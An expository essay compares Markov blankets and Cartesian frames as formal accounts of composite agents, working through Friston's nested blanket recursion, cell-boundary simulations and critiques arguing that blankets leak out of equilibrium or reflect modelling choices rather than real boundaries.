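# Nested Markov Blankets and Cartesian Subagents as Accounts of Agents Made of Agents

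## Two ways to say where an agent ends

Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists use "agent" to mean a system that responds to its surroundings and acts on them. Many agents consist of other agents. Cells make up an animal, employees make up a company, and several AI models can work on one task as a team. Describing such arrangements exactly requires a rule for where one agent stops and the next begins, and researchers have proposed two. Some use Markov blankets, which separate variables according to the information they carry about one another. Others use Cartesian frames, which separate what an agent can choose from what its surroundings can do.

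A description of a system may not settle how many agents it contains. Suppose Alice and Bob share a button that each can choose to press, and it goes down if at least one of them does. This lights a lamp in the next room, unless the wiring fails. Someone who watches only the lamp could reasonably treat the pair as a single agent that sends signals. Alice, who has to guess what Bob will do, counts two agents. Their manager, who gives orders to the team but pays its members separately, counts three: Alice, Bob and the team.

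### Boundaries drawn by information

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988, in his work on reasoning under uncertainty. He defined them for Bayesian networks, diagrams in which every variable is a node and an arrow runs from one variable (the parent) to another (the child) if the first directly influences the second. The arrows never form a loop. The Markov blanket of a node consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents, or co-parents.

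*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) adapts Pearl's textbook example of a house alarm. A burglar or a cat causes motion. Motion sets off the alarm, and so can a power surge. The blanket of "motion" therefore contains the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the surge. A neighbour who hears the alarm may telephone, but someone who already knows those four facts learns nothing more from the call about whether anything moved.

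The surge looks out of place in that list, since it has nothing to do with motion. The button shows why it belongs. Draw arrows from Alice's choice and from Bob's choice to the button, and one from the button to the lamp. Suppose that each of them decides by tossing a coin. Before anyone looks at the button, Bob's choice carries no information about Alice's. Now look, and find the button down. The chance that Alice pressed it is two in three. If it turns out that Bob pressed, her chance falls back to one half; if he did not, she must have. So the button alone does not separate Alice from the rest of the network, and her blanket has to contain Bob as well. (The co-parents are easy to get wrong. A figure caption in Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), *The Markov blankets of life*, has "parents' children" instead, which would be siblings.)

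A second definition leaves arrows out and works with probabilities alone: the blanket of a variable is the smallest set that makes it independent of everything else. For a whole system with internal states μ, external states η and a blanket that consists of states s and a, Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, writes the condition as

p(μ, η | s, a) = p(μ | s, a) · p(η | s, a).

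In words, someone who knows the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by looking outside. Pearson also measures how badly a candidate blanket fails, using conditional mutual information, which is how much you can still learn about one variable from another once a third is fixed. It is zero exactly when the third variable screens off the other two from each other. For Alice and Bob, it is about 0.19 bits with the button fixed, compared with zero when the button's state is unknown.

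The two definitions agree if the network is faithful, meaning that the probabilities contain no independencies beyond those that the arrows imply. *A Recursive Decomposition Framework for Causal Structure Learning* (2026) makes this assumption explicit, but the button violates it. The family-tree recipe puts Alice, Bob and the lamp in the button's blanket. But Alice's and Bob's choices already determine the button's state, so the smallest screening set leaves out the lamp.

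A set of nodes can have a blanket too. If Alice and Bob are both inside, the button alone screens them from the lamp. Alice, Bob and the pair therefore each have a blanket, which matches the manager's count of three. But the lamp, which nobody counted as an agent, also has one.

### From networks to living things

Pearl's blanket saved work in estimating a variable, because one could look only at that variable's blanket and ignore the rest. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), a survey of methods for recovering causal structure from data, still gives blankets a central role in several algorithms. In *Life as we know it* (2013), the neuroscientist Karl Friston used the idea more ambitiously. He argued that blankets will almost inevitably form wherever parts of the physical world interact only over short distances, and that a living thing is a system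 with such a blanket around it.

Friston divides the blanket into sensory states, which carry outside influence in, and active states, which carry inside influence out. In a cell, the sensory states are those of the membrane's surface, and the active states are those of structures such as the actin filaments, the protein fibres beneath the membrane that push and pull it into shape. External states affect the membrane, the membrane affects the cell's interior, the interior affects the filaments, and the filaments affect the cell's surroundings. Friston says a candle flame has no blanket, because the flow of gas destroys any arrangement of the flame's molecules almost at once.

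Which states are external depends on whose blanket is being considered. In *Knowing one's place*, Friston, Levin and colleagues (2015) simulated eight cells that sort themselves into a simple body with a head and a tail. For any one cell, the other seven are among the external states, just as Bob is among the external states for Alice.

According to the free energy principle, a system that keeps its blanket behaves as if it were inferring the causes of its sensory states and acting to make those states less surprising. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) bases the argument on three assumptions: the states follow regular dynamics with random noise, the long-run frequency of each state stays constant, and a blanket separates inside from outside. Under these assumptions, internal and active states tend to drift back towards the conditions in which the system usually finds itself.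 This amounts to reducing surprise, the negative logarithm of a probability. The inferential reading treats the internal states as encoding a belief q about the external states and defines the free energy as F = −log p(s, a) + D, where D measures how far q lies from the belief that Bayes' rule would give for the same blanket states. The probabilities come from a generative model, a model of how outside causes produce sensory states. Since D is never negative, F is an upper bound on surprise, and a system that lowers F lowers that bound. Changing the internal states can reduce D, which corresponds to perception, and changing the active states can reduce the surprise itself, which corresponds to action. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* acknowledges that calling q a "belief" is an interpretation the dynamics do not require, and Pearson notes that a blanket is necessary for the inferential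 reading but not sufficient. The reading also needs constant long-run frequencies and a smooth relation between the average internal state and the average external state for each blanket state.

Friston has continued to credit the term to Pearl, for instance in the monograph *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019). Bruineberg and colleagues think this continuity is misleading. They propose the term "Pearl blankets" for the tool that helps a scientist reason about a model, and "Friston blankets" for the supposed boundary in the world between an organism and its surroundings. They also point out that the standard picture of a Friston blanket has arrows running in a circle, from outside to inside and back, so it is not a Bayesian network. A node's parents, children and co-parents are guaranteed to screen it off only where there are no loops, so in a system with loops one has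 to check the independence separately. This undermines the idea that Friston blankets follow from Pearl blankets.

### Boundaries drawn by choice

A Cartesian frame contains no probabilities. It consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function A × E → W that assigns to each pair of options the possible world it produces. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, present it as a generalised decision matrix, with the agent's options as rows, the environment's options as columns and worlds as entries. If the only thing worth recording about a world is whether the button ends up down or up, this is Alice's frame:

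| Alice's frame | Bob presses | Bob refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Alice presses | down | down |
| Alice refrains | down | up |

The frame represents Bob as two columns. It doesn't specify what Alice wants, what she will do or how likely Bob is to press. A row can stand for a single movement, such as "press", or a whole policy, such as "press unless Bob does", and the theory treats both the same way.

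The team has four joint options, one for each combination of what Alice and Bob do, and its environment has a single option, in which nothing further happens. Three of the four rows read "down". Garrabrant and colleagues argue that two acts with the same outcome in every environment are, as far as the agent is concerned, the same act, so they delete duplicate rows, and duplicate columns likewise. Two frames are equivalent if they match, up to relabelling, after this clean-up. The order of deletion makes no difference, as *Biextensional Equivalence*, one of Garrabrant's earlier posts, points out. What remains of the team's frame is this:

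| The team's frame | Nothing else happens |
|---|---|
| At least one presses | down |
| Neither presses | up |

If the worlds had included who pressed the button, all four rows would have differed and stayed. Whether two options are the same therefore depends on how much detail the worlds contain.

Agent and environment play symmetrical parts in the definition, so anyone can swap them by transposing the matrix. If Alice's frame is transposed, the result is Bob's, with Alice as the columns. The transposed team frame has one row:

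| The team's frame, transposed | At least one presses | Neither presses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else happens | down | up |

This is the position of a bystander who has no choice to make and for whom the team is the weather.

### Ensuring, controlling and observing

Most frameworks for describing agents start with outputs and inputs. Garrabrant derives counterparts of both from the matrix.

An agent ensures a property of the world if at least one of its rows has that property in every column. Alice can ensure that the button goes down, because her first row is "down" in every column. She cannot ensure that it stays up, because Bob may press it. An agent controls a property if it can ensure both the property and its opposite, so neither Alice nor Bob controls the button. The team does, because one of its rows is "down" and the other is "up".

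The standard is severe. Suppose that the button can jam:

| The team with a faulty button | Button works | Button jams |
|---|---|---|
| At least one presses | down | jammed |
| Neither presses | up | jammed |

Now the team can ensure neither "down" nor "up", so it no longer has control. This would be true even if the button jammed only once in a million years, because the frame doesn't represent how often each column occurs. Garrabrant and colleagues list a probability measure over environments among the things still to add.

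Observing is the counterpart of input, and the definition is less obvious. An agent observes a property if, for any two of its options, it also has an option that acts like the first wherever the property holds and like the second wherever it does not. To see this at work the worlds must record who pressed:

| Alice with one conditional option | Bob presses | Bob refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Press | both | Alice only |
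| Refrain | Bob only | nobody |
| Press only if Bob refrains | Bob only | Alice only |

The third row shows that Alice reacts to Bob. By the definition, however, she observes whether he presses only if she has every combination of responses, and she lacks the option to press if Bob presses and refrain if he refrains, with the outcomes "both" and "nobody". If she had that fourth option, she would observe whether he presses.

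It follows that no agent can observe what it controls, so long as its environment has at least one option. To "observe" something in this sense is to be free to let one's choice depend on it, whether or not one can see it. For the team to observe whether its working button is down, it would need an option that amounts to "if the button is down, act as if neither presses; if it is up, act as if someone does". If that option left the button down, it would have to match "neither presses", which leaves the button up. If it left the button up, it would have to match "someone presses", which puts the button down. Both cases are contradictory, so no such option can exist. The bystander, by contrast, observes everything, because it has only one option and that option satisfies any conditional policy.

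Scott Garrabrant, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that works on the theory of AI safety, published these definitions in a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum in 2020. His 2021 paper with Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild presented part of the theory to philosophers. Cartesian frames are Chu spaces, which mathematicians had already studied. In *Cartesian Frames*, the slides for an October talk, Garrabrant (2020) names three "conceptual parents": game theory, Marcus Hutter's model of an agent that exchanges actions and observations with an environment, and Pearl's work on causality. Friston also drew on Pearl, from whom he took the Markov blanket, while Garrabrant took the ambition to start from a large unstructured object and work out time and influence from its patterns.

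### What a theory of composite agents should deliver

An account of agents made of agents first needs to specify what makes something part of a larger agent. For example, Alice is part of the team and the lamp is not, although both are connected to the button. Kirchhoff and colleagues use Markov blankets made up of smaller blankets, and Garrabrant uses a relation called subagency between Cartesian frames.

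A good formalism also has to let its users change scale without starting again. Garrabrant and colleagues use the example of a corporation, which can be described as one agent, as a set of departments or as individual staff. A personal assistant might be part of the sales department and of the corporation but not of the finance department, and the formalism should preserve these relationships as the description gets coarser or finer.

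Calling the whole an agent is the hardest step to justify. Kirchhoff and colleagues count any system with a Markov blanket as a rudimentary agent, but this includes a pair of coupled pendulums, so they add a condition to pick out the autonomous ones. Garrabrant's theory takes free choice as its starting point, and its rules would allow a frame for the button with "go down" and "stick" as its options. The case for the team is at least stronger, because the pair can settle whether the button goes down and neither member can alone. But two strangers, each with a finger on the same button, would have the same matrix.

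## How blankets are built out of blankets

In the free energy literature, large things get their boundaries from the boundaries of smaller things. Friston gives the full construction in *A free energy principle for a particular physics*. He arrives at it by asking what physicists mean by a "state". For example, they describe a planet by its position and velocity, and add random noise for everything they leave out. Friston asks what has these states and where the noise comes from. His answer is deliberately circular. A state is a summary of some thing's Markov blanket, and a thing, which he calls a "particle" whatever its size, is a set of internal states together with their blanket. Those internal and blanket states are summaries of the blankets of smaller particles, and so on down, so he never has to say what the smallest thing is.

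He illustrates this by zooming in on the solar system. From far away, the Earth is little more than a position, a velocity and some radiation, which describe its surface as a whole. Closer up, the surface consists of weather and geography, and a city on it consists of commuters coming and going each day. Each commuter also has a surface with a brain behind it, and the brain is made of cells with membranes. At every stage the observer sees only surfaces and must zoom in further to see what lies beneath them.

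### Group, reduce, repeat

Friston builds his hierarchy from the bottom up. He starts with an equation for how each state changes over time:

dxₙ/dt = fₙ + Σₘ λₙₘ xₘ + ωₙ

Here fₙ is a baseline drift, λₙₘ is how strongly state m affects state n, and ωₙ is random noise. Each xₙ can consist of several numbers, such as a position and a velocity. Many of the λs have to be zero, because if every state directly affected every other, there would be no boundaries to find.

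The first step is to group the states into particles. The λs define a network, with an arrow wherever one state directly affects another. Friston picks the most densely connected state and some of its closest neighbours as the internal states of the first particle. He then takes their parents, children and co-parents as the blanket, though because the network has loops, this blanket is not guaranteed to make the internal states conditionally independent of the states outside it. He repeats the procedure on the remaining states until every state belongs to a particle. Towards the end he usually runs out of candidates for internal states, so the last particles may consist only of blanket states.

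Next, Friston removes the internal states. They can affect other particles only through their own blanket, so the blankets are enough to describe how particles affect one another. The internal states still influence their own blanket, so he writes their average value for each blanket state into the blanket's equation and treats their moment-to-moment deviations from that average as noise.

This works only if the interior settles much faster than the blanket changes. Suppose Alice has held a grudge against Bob for years without showing it. The grudge is an internal state, but it is not a quick fluctuation around an average set by her visible behaviour, so a description that averages it out will fail to predict when she acts on it.

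The blanket states that remain are still too many, so Friston thins them out by speed. Take a blanket that consists of two patches of membrane, and let b₁ and b₂ be how much warmer each patch is than its surroundings. Each patch loses heat slowly to the surroundings and quickly to the other patch:

db₁/dt = −5.5 b₁ + 4.5 b₂

db₂/dt = 4.5 b₁ − 5.5 b₂

Adding and subtracting these equations shows that the average of the two temperatures shrinks at a rate of 1 per second and the difference between them at a rate of 10 per second. After half a second, 61% of the average remains, but less than 1% of the difference does. A mode is a combination of variables that decays at its own rate, so the average is a slow mode of this blanket and the difference is a fast one. The modes are the eigenvectors of the matrix of coefficients, and the real parts of the eigenvalues (here −1 and −10) give the rates.

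Friston keeps the slow modes as the states of the next level up. Someone who looks at the membrane once a second can use the average temperature to predict the next reading. They can't use the temperature difference, because it vanishes between readings, and any difference they see next comes from a new disturbance. At that pace a fast mode looks like noise, and Friston thinks all noise consists of states that change too quickly for anyone to track. So he removes the fast modes as variables and adds their fluctuations to the noise term of the next level, along with those from the interiors. The sum of many small independent fluctuations has a roughly bell-shaped distribution, as his equation assumes.

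The slow modes obey an equation of the same form as the first one, with new values for the drift, the coupling and the noise, so Friston can group them into particles again. Physicists call this kind of procedure renormalisation. Averaging over some variables can remove the independence between others, so he has to look for blankets again in each round. Each round also leaves fewer states, which change more slowly and with less noise. Friston connects this with the difference between very small things, where random fluctuations dominate, and bodies like planets, whose motion is almost deterministic.

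### A soup of molecules and a brain

Friston tests the procedure on a simulated soup of 128 "macromolecules". Seven numbers describe each molecule: two for position, two for velocity and three for a chemical state that varies chaotically. Molecules affect only neighbours within one unit. Neighbours attract each other if their chemical states are similar and repel each other otherwise. A general pull towards the centre keeps the soup together.

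After 2,048 simulated seconds, Friston takes the eight most densely connected molecules as internal and works out their blanket. The eight form a short rod. Active molecules surround it and support a layer of sensory molecules that face the rest of the soup. He compares the result to a bacterium with a skeleton beneath its surface. It does look like one, and the layers formed without being programmed in. But Friston chose the number eight, and a different number would have given a different boundary.

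Friston then applies the full recursion. The first grouping sorts 896 states into 128 particles, which only recovers the molecules. After one reduction, the 128 molecules are grouped into 18 particles, which he suggests reading as cells. After a second reduction, the 18 cells are grouped into two particles, which could stand for something like a colony of bacteria.

These labels are generous, since only five of the 18 "cells" and one of the two "colonies" have any internal states. The other 13 cells are boundaries with nothing inside them, although the monograph begins by assuming that a thing must have internal states to exist. Friston also fixed in advance how many internal states a particle could have at each level (one, then four, then one), and he acknowledges that his way of partitioning a system is one of many. The soup example therefore shows that the recursion runs and produces a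 hierarchy, but not that the soup contained 18 distinct things before he analysed it.

In *Parcels and particles*, Friston, Fagerholm and colleagues (2020) applied the same recursion to 360 brain scans of one person watching moving dots. They divided the brain into 1,024 patches and estimated which patches influence which. They excluded influences over more than 32 millimetres, except between corresponding areas of the two hemispheres, then dropped nearly 60% of the remaining connections because the data did not support them. The recursion grouped the patches into 57 particles, then five roughly the size of the brain's lobes, and finally one. A typical disturbance lasted about a second at the bottom of the hierarchy and about ten seconds at the top.

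Friston and colleagues point out that the procedure makes things slower by construction, because it discards the fast modes, so the result is not a discovery that large brain regions work slowly. Some of the particles are also strange. One of the five at the third level consists of a single sensory state. The particle that represents the entire brain has eight internal states, 24 sensory states and no active states, which is odd even though the person being scanned was lying still. The team originally wanted a practical tool for dividing up brain scans, but offered the analysis as a case study instead, partly because the question of whether the partition is unique proved too involved.

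### The argument for ensembles

The recursion finds particles in whatever dynamics the analyst supplies. Why smaller systems should form a larger one is a separate question, which Kirchhoff and colleagues had taken up a year before the monograph. They start from the fact that life is nested. Cells form tissues, tissues form organs, and organs form organisms, which live in societies and ecosystems. At each level we can tell one system from another, and they take this to imply that each system has a blanket. The definition of a blanket doesn't mention size, so the same division into internal, sensory, active and external states can recur at every level. A large blanket and its internal states then consist of small blankets and their internal states.

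This shows only that blankets could be nested. Kirchhoff and colleagues explain what holds an ensemble together by a difference in speed. In many physical and chemical systems, fast activity among the parts produces a slow overall pattern, which then constrains the parts. They hold that an ensemble has a blanket of its own only if its collective behaviour feeds back on its members in this way and helps to sustain the whole. The muscle cells of a heart would pass this test because they contract in time with the common beat, but people waiting at a bus stop presumably would not. The members of an ensemble keep their own blankets, so they tend both to merge into a whole and to preserve themselves individually.

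According to Kirchhoff and colleagues, the hierarchy can also extend past the skin. Their example is the water boatman, an insect that breathes underwater by trapping air bubbles with tiny hairs on its abdomen. Oxygen from the water refills the bubbles, so the insect can stay under for a long time. They argue that the bubbles belong to the insect's Markov blanket, because without them it could not keep its free energy low.

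Both parts of the argument are missing a crucial step. We can tell a wave from the rest of the sea without knowing whether any set of variables screens it off, so being distinguishable does not guarantee a blanket. The water boatman needs its bubbles, but it also needs its gut, so need alone does not put the bubbles on its boundary. Kirchhoff and colleagues would have to show that the state of the bubbles separates the insect's interior from the pond, and they provide no evidence that it does. They also say explicitly that they have not shown that nested blankets form by themselves, and refer the reader to simulations for that.

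*Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) still uses the nested picture. It describes cells with their own blankets inside an organism that also has one, and suggests that social groups and colonies could be understood the same way.

### Sixteen cells that become a boundary

Four of the five people who made the ensemble argument also helped write *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation* (Palacios, Razi and colleagues, 2020), which simulates sixteen cells on a plane. Each cell has its own internal, sensory and active states. It can move and release three chemical signals that fade exponentially with distance. It senses its own signals and the total arriving from the other fifteen cells.

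Every cell can become one of three types, named after the role it will play in the larger system: internal, active or sensory. At the start it is undecided, with some probability for each type. All the cells share the same expectations about what a cell of each type releases and senses:

| Type of cell | Signal it releases | Signals it expects from other cells |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | internal | internal, active |
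| Active | active | internal, active, sensory |
| Sensory | sensory | active, sensory |

These expectations are the simulation's "prior beliefs", though only in an as-if sense. Palacios and colleagues compare them to a genetic code. The table follows the pattern of a Markov blanket. Internal and sensory cells expect nothing from each other, and the active cells are between them.

Each cell minimises its own free energy, which the simulation simplifies to the squared difference between the signals the cell senses and those it expects, weighted by how reliable each signal is. A cell can reduce the difference by revising its probabilities of being each type, by changing what it releases or by moving. A cell that is probably internal but picks up a strong sensory signal can therefore move away from the source or become an active cell.

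The sixteen cells settled into a body with an internal cell in the middle, a ring of active cells around it and sensory cells on the outside. Palacios and colleagues specified neither this layout nor the number of cells of each type, whereas Friston and his co-authors had specified the final layout in their earlier simulation of a body with a head and a tail. The rings follow from the table and the way signals fade with distance. An internal cell can avoid the sensory signal only if the sensory cells are far away, and an active cell needs both of the other types nearby. With the active cells in between, every cell gets roughly the signals it expects.

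The second simulation has sixteen groups of sixteen cells, or 256 in all. Each cell now has to determine both its own role within its group and its group's role among the sixteen groups. The table above applies at both levels. A group's signal to the other groups is the average of what its members release. To save computing time, Palacios and colleagues simulated only one group cell by cell and assumed that the other fifteen behaved like it on average.

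The layout appeared again at both levels. Cells formed groups with internal, active and sensory cells, and these groups formed a larger body with internal, active and sensory groups. In the group that Palacios and colleagues simulated in full, the cells settled into their roles almost at once. The group's role took longer to settle, and one cell remained uncertain about it until the last time step, but all the cells eventually inferred that theirs was an active group. Total free energy fell as the structure formed.

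Palacios and colleagues identify the Markov blankets by cell type. A cell whose most probable type is "sensory" counts as part of the blanket's sensory states, and the other types are treated the same way. They argue that the layout creates the independence that a Markov blanket requires because signals have a limited range, but they do not measure this independence. An exponentially fading signal never disappears completely, and about 5% of it is left at a distance of three units. Another problem is that nothing exists outside the sixteen cells in the first simulation, as they note, so the outer ring has no external states to separate from the interior. In the second simulation, each group has other groups around it, but the body they form still has nothing outside it.

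Palacios and colleagues also built much of the result into the simulation. They chose the three roles and their signals, assigned every cell to its group, and started the simulation close to its final state. Small random changes in the starting positions made no difference, but cells that began too far away could fail to form a boundary. Small changes to how fast the signals fade or how easily the cells move altered the final arrangement, for instance by producing more than one internal cell. Larger systems were harder to set up.

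The simulations show that cells can build a boundary around themselves, and that groups of cells can do the same, if every cell has suitable expectations about the types. Palacios and colleagues claim no more than this. They deny that hierarchical organisation is "an emergent feature of any coupled random dynamical systems" and say that it requires the right sort of generative model. Friston's monograph, however, describes the details of the molecular soup as unimportant, because any coupled random dynamical system would give similar results. Both statements can be true because they concern different processes. Friston's grouping procedure will sort the states of almost any sparsely connected system into particles, but the parts of a system much more rarely arrange themselves into a boundary and stay there.

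In *Neural and phenotypic representation under the free-energy principle*, Ramstead, Hesp and colleagues (2020) let group membership emerge from the simulation instead of setting it by hand, although they still fixed the number of groups. Each of 256 simulated neurons infers which of two groups it belongs to and whether it is in that group's interior or its blanket. A neuron in the interior of one group expects to be twice as far from the members of the other group as from its own group's blanket. The neurons sorted themselves into groups whose activity carried information about a stimulus. Ramstead and colleagues also explain that the cells in all these models cooperate because they share the same generative model, so the arrangement that minimises each cell's free energy also minimises the group's. It is harder to say whether the group thereby has a generative model of its own.

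### What makes something a part

In Friston's recursion, a particle is part of a larger particle if the slow modes of its blanket are among the larger particle's internal or blanket states. So a skin cell, which sits on the body's boundary, is as much a part of the body as a liver cell. Friston defines particles only in relation to two neighbouring levels, so one has to go up through the tissue and the organ to show that a cell is part of an animal.

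The whole is built from its parts' blankets, not their internal states. Suppose Alice and Bob exchange glances before either touches the button. Alice's thoughts are internal states, while her glances and her finger belong to her blanket. At the level of the team, Alice is represented only by the slow pattern in how she glances and presses. Her thoughts matter only through their average effect on that pattern and the noise they add to it. If Bob were replaced by a machine with the same habits and the same amount of noise, the team would have the same states.

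*Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* instead sorts the members' blanket states by the direction each one faces. Alice's finger faces outwards, to the world beyond the team, so it belongs to the team's blanket. Her glances at Bob face inwards, so they become internal states of the team, as do both members' thoughts. For the team to count as an agent in its own right, three conditions must hold. Alice and Bob may affect each other only through their blankets, so neither's thoughts can directly affect the other's. Each must think faster than the two interact. The team as a whole must also keep returning to its usual states, with long-run frequencies that stay constant.

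On this account, the members' thoughts are inside the team, as they are for Kirchhoff and colleagues. In practice the disagreement with Friston's monograph is smaller than it sounds, because the second condition allows the analyst to average over the fast activity within each member. But the two accounts place the boundary differently. By the direction rule, someone who deals only with colleagues contributes nothing to a company's blanket. Under Friston's recursion, the slow modes of that person's blanket become states of the company like anyone else's, and the next round of grouping determines whether they lie inside the company or in its blanket.

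Friston's version of parthood is also exclusive. Each state goes into exactly one particle, so nothing can be part of two wholes at the same level. A personal assistant can belong to both the sales department and the corporation, because the corporation is one level up, but an accountant who works mornings in sales and afternoons in finance can't belong to both departments. *A Matter of Time* (2026) drops this restriction. It describes an organism as a set of nested and partly overlapping blankets, some around metabolic processes and others around sensing and responding. The accountant could then be part of both departments, but no single blanket would mark the edge of the organism.

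## Whether nested blankets exist and which one is the agent

Friston's recursion infers blankets from direct links without checking that they make the inside independent of the outside. It repeats this inference in every round, so if the inference is unsound, it can misidentify blankets at every level of the hierarchy.

### Boundaries that leak

The shortcut looks safe. If the inside and the outside have no direct links, anything that passes between them has to go through the blanket, so someone who knows the blanket should have nothing more to learn from the outside. This does hold for many systems at equilibrium, where a film of the system would look as plausible backwards as forwards. The probability of a state then depends only on its energy. Without direct links, the energy splits into a part that involves the internal states μ and the blanket b, and a part that involves the blanket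 and the external states η:

p(μ, b, η) ∝ exp(−E₁(μ, b)) · exp(−E₂(b, η))

Once b is fixed, one factor depends only on the inside and the other only on the outside, so the inside and outside are independent given the blanket.

Living things are not at equilibrium. They take in food and give off heat, and a film of them looks absurd in reverse. To see how this can spoil a blanket, suppose that Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms and watch the same thermometer on a screen. The reading r wanders around its average, and each of them keeps a running estimate (x for Alice, y for Bob) that trails behind it:

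dr/dt = −r + noise

dx/dt = r − x + noise

dy/dt = r − y + noise

Alice and Bob never communicate, and neither affects the thermometer, but their estimates are still dependent given the current reading. If the reading is average but Bob's estimate is high, it was probably warmer a moment ago, so Alice's estimate is probably high too. With three independent noise terms of equal strength, the conditional mutual information is about 0.03 bits. If the reading responded to each of them as strongly as they respond to it, and weakly enough for the system to settle, the system would be at equilibrium and the conditional mutual information would be zero.

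In *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022), Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues looked for such leaks in two standard models. One is a pair of Lorenz systems, each a set of three equations with chaotic solutions. One variable in each system interacts directly with the other system, and these two variables form the candidate blanket, leaving two internal variables and two external ones. Friston and several co-authors had already reported a blanket for this pair, but only after replacing the true distribution with a bell-shaped approximation. Aguilera and colleagues ran ten million simulations from random starting points and sorted the results into a histogram with 25 bins for each variable.

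The conditional mutual information was above zero when the two systems were coupled and close to zero when they were not. The uncoupled case is an important control because ten million runs leave most of the histogram's roughly 244 million cells empty, and a histogram that sparse can make independent variables appear dependent.

The other model avoids this problem because it is small enough to calculate exactly. It is a kinetic Ising model, a network of six units that each take the value +1 or −1. One unit updates at a time, and it tends towards whichever value its weighted inputs favour. When all the links had the same strength, the network was at equilibrium and the conditional mutual information was zero. Aguilera and colleagues then drew the strengths at random for 10,000 networks, so that one unit could affect another more than it was affected in return. In these networks the blanket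 leaked, and it tended to leak more the further the network was from equilibrium. They measured that distance by entropy production, which is zero when any sequence of states is as likely as its reverse. The leak was especially noticeable near the transition between ordered and disordered behaviour.

Advocates of the free energy principle have several replies. When earlier work by Aguilera and others found that blankets are rare in linear systems out of equilibrium, Friston objected that linear models describe living things poorly. That objection doesn't apply to the Lorenz and Ising models, which are nonlinear. Conor Heins and Lancelot Da Costa make a more promising suggestion, that blankets may appear in systems with very many variables that interact only with their neighbours. Heins also co-wrote the knitting paper, which calls this idea a speculation and acknowledges that six variables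 are too few to test it.

Friston and his collaborators have also narrowed the definition to require a particular pattern of influences among internal, external, sensory and active states. Bruineberg and colleagues consider this an arbitrary assumption. They point out that a "sparse coupling conjecture" was in the first version of a 2022 paper by Friston and others but not the second. In a commentary on their work, Miguel Aguilera and Christopher Buckley add that the required pattern is so specific that few natural boundaries are likely to have it.

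Even a blanket that held perfectly at each moment would be a problem, because it would rule out the kind of memory that makes an agent interesting. Nathaniel Virgo, Fernando Rosas and Martin Biehl point out that if the current blanket states screen off the inside, the inside cannot contain more information about the outside than those states do. But someone who closes their eyes in a familiar room still knows where the furniture is. Alice's estimate also contains information that the current blanket states lack, because it retains traces of earlier readings. A 2021 paper by Thomas Parr and others makes room for memory by letting the system leave its steady state for a while, but Bruineberg and colleagues reply that the most interesting uses of the free energy principle then no longer involve the blankets it started from.

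The best solution is probably to define the blanket over whole paths through time instead of momentary states. Some recent versions of the principle do this, and Aguilera and colleagues leave them out of their test. If we know the thermometer's entire record, Bob's estimate gives us no further information about Alice's. This works as long as no single blanket variable responds directly to both sides. The button responds to both Alice and Bob, so their presses would be statistically dependent even given a complete record of when it was down.

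The change complicates nested blankets. Friston's recursion averages the internal states for each current blanket state. If only the blanket's history screens off the internal states, that average also depends on the history, so the next level up has to keep a record of the past that the recursion was supposed to discard.

One could also accept approximate blankets, since 0.03 bits is a small leak. But that requires choosing a threshold for how large a leak to allow, and whether a system has a boundary may depend on the threshold.

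### A feature of the model or of the world

Bruineberg and colleagues mainly object that a blanket is a feature of a model, and that finding one does not tell us where an organism ends. This objection would hold even if every blanket screened perfectly.

Their argument starts from the definition of a blanket, which exists only relative to a network of variables and the dependencies among them. Someone has to choose that network based on what they want to explain and what they can measure, and a different network can have different blankets. Scientists usually prefer the simplest network that accounts for their data, so they will not model single neurons if their scanner records blocks of brain tissue.

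Bruineberg and colleagues illustrate this with the simulation in Friston's *Life as we know it*, in which a soup of particles forms a blob. Friston linked two particles if one affected the other electrochemically, but ignored the Newtonian forces also in the simulation. Including those forces could have produced a different boundary. In his later soup simulation, a different number of internal molecules could also have changed the boundary.

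We need a reason to think that one network matches the world better than the others before we can treat its blanket as the real edge of something. We cannot get this reason from the blanket, because we have to choose the network before we can calculate the blanket. And if we already know which network has its boundaries in the right places, we learn little more from the blanket. Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants real boundaries from Markov blankets has to add premises about how the mathematics relates to the world, and that all the interesting conclusions may come from those premises.

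They add an example in which the boundary is in the wrong place. A patient's leg can kick because the patient decides to move it or because a doctor taps the knee with a hammer. Both act through the same spinal neurons. In a simple network, the motor command and the hammer are both parents of these neurons. If the motor command is internal, the hammer is its co-parent and so belongs to the blanket. This makes the hammer part of the patient's boundary, just as the button made Bob part of Alice's.

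Rainer Spiegel, a physician, objects that this gets the neurology wrong. The knee-jerk reflex does not involve the patient's intentions, so they should not be in the network. Without them, the hammer is a sensory state, the spinal neurons are internal and the kick is active, as they should be. Bruineberg and colleagues accept the correction. But it doesn't show that blankets can be used to discover boundaries, because Spiegel got the right answer by changing the network. People can also move their legs on purpose, and a network that covers both cases has to include the motor command again. Spiegel thinks that a more realistic network, with hormones and blood salts that alter the reflex, would again have strange boundaries.

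Adding detail to the network can also move the hammer off the blanket. If the network includes the tendon and the nerve that carries its signal, then the nerve is the co-parent and the hammer is outside the blanket. But there is no obvious place to stop adding detail. The chemicals in the synapse lie between the nerve and the spinal neurons, so by this reasoning the body's sensory boundary would move further inwards each time the network included a finer step.

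*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the paper with 35 commentaries. Several free energy theorists, including Maxwell Ramstead, replied that "Pearl blankets" and "Friston blankets" are the same mathematical object in two settings. Bruineberg and colleagues deny this. For example, in a process where the next state depends only on the current one, the present separates the past from the future, so it is a Markov blanket in Pearl's sense, but Friston's definition excludes it. They seem to be right that the definitions differ, though this does not settle whether either kind of blanket can identify something real.

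Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept that the two uses differ but object to the sharp line between them. They see a continuum from treating blankets as tools to treating them as part of the world. Bruineberg and colleagues like this idea but separate it from their own distinction, since one can use a Friston blanket as a mere tool or a Pearl blanket to find a real feature of the world.

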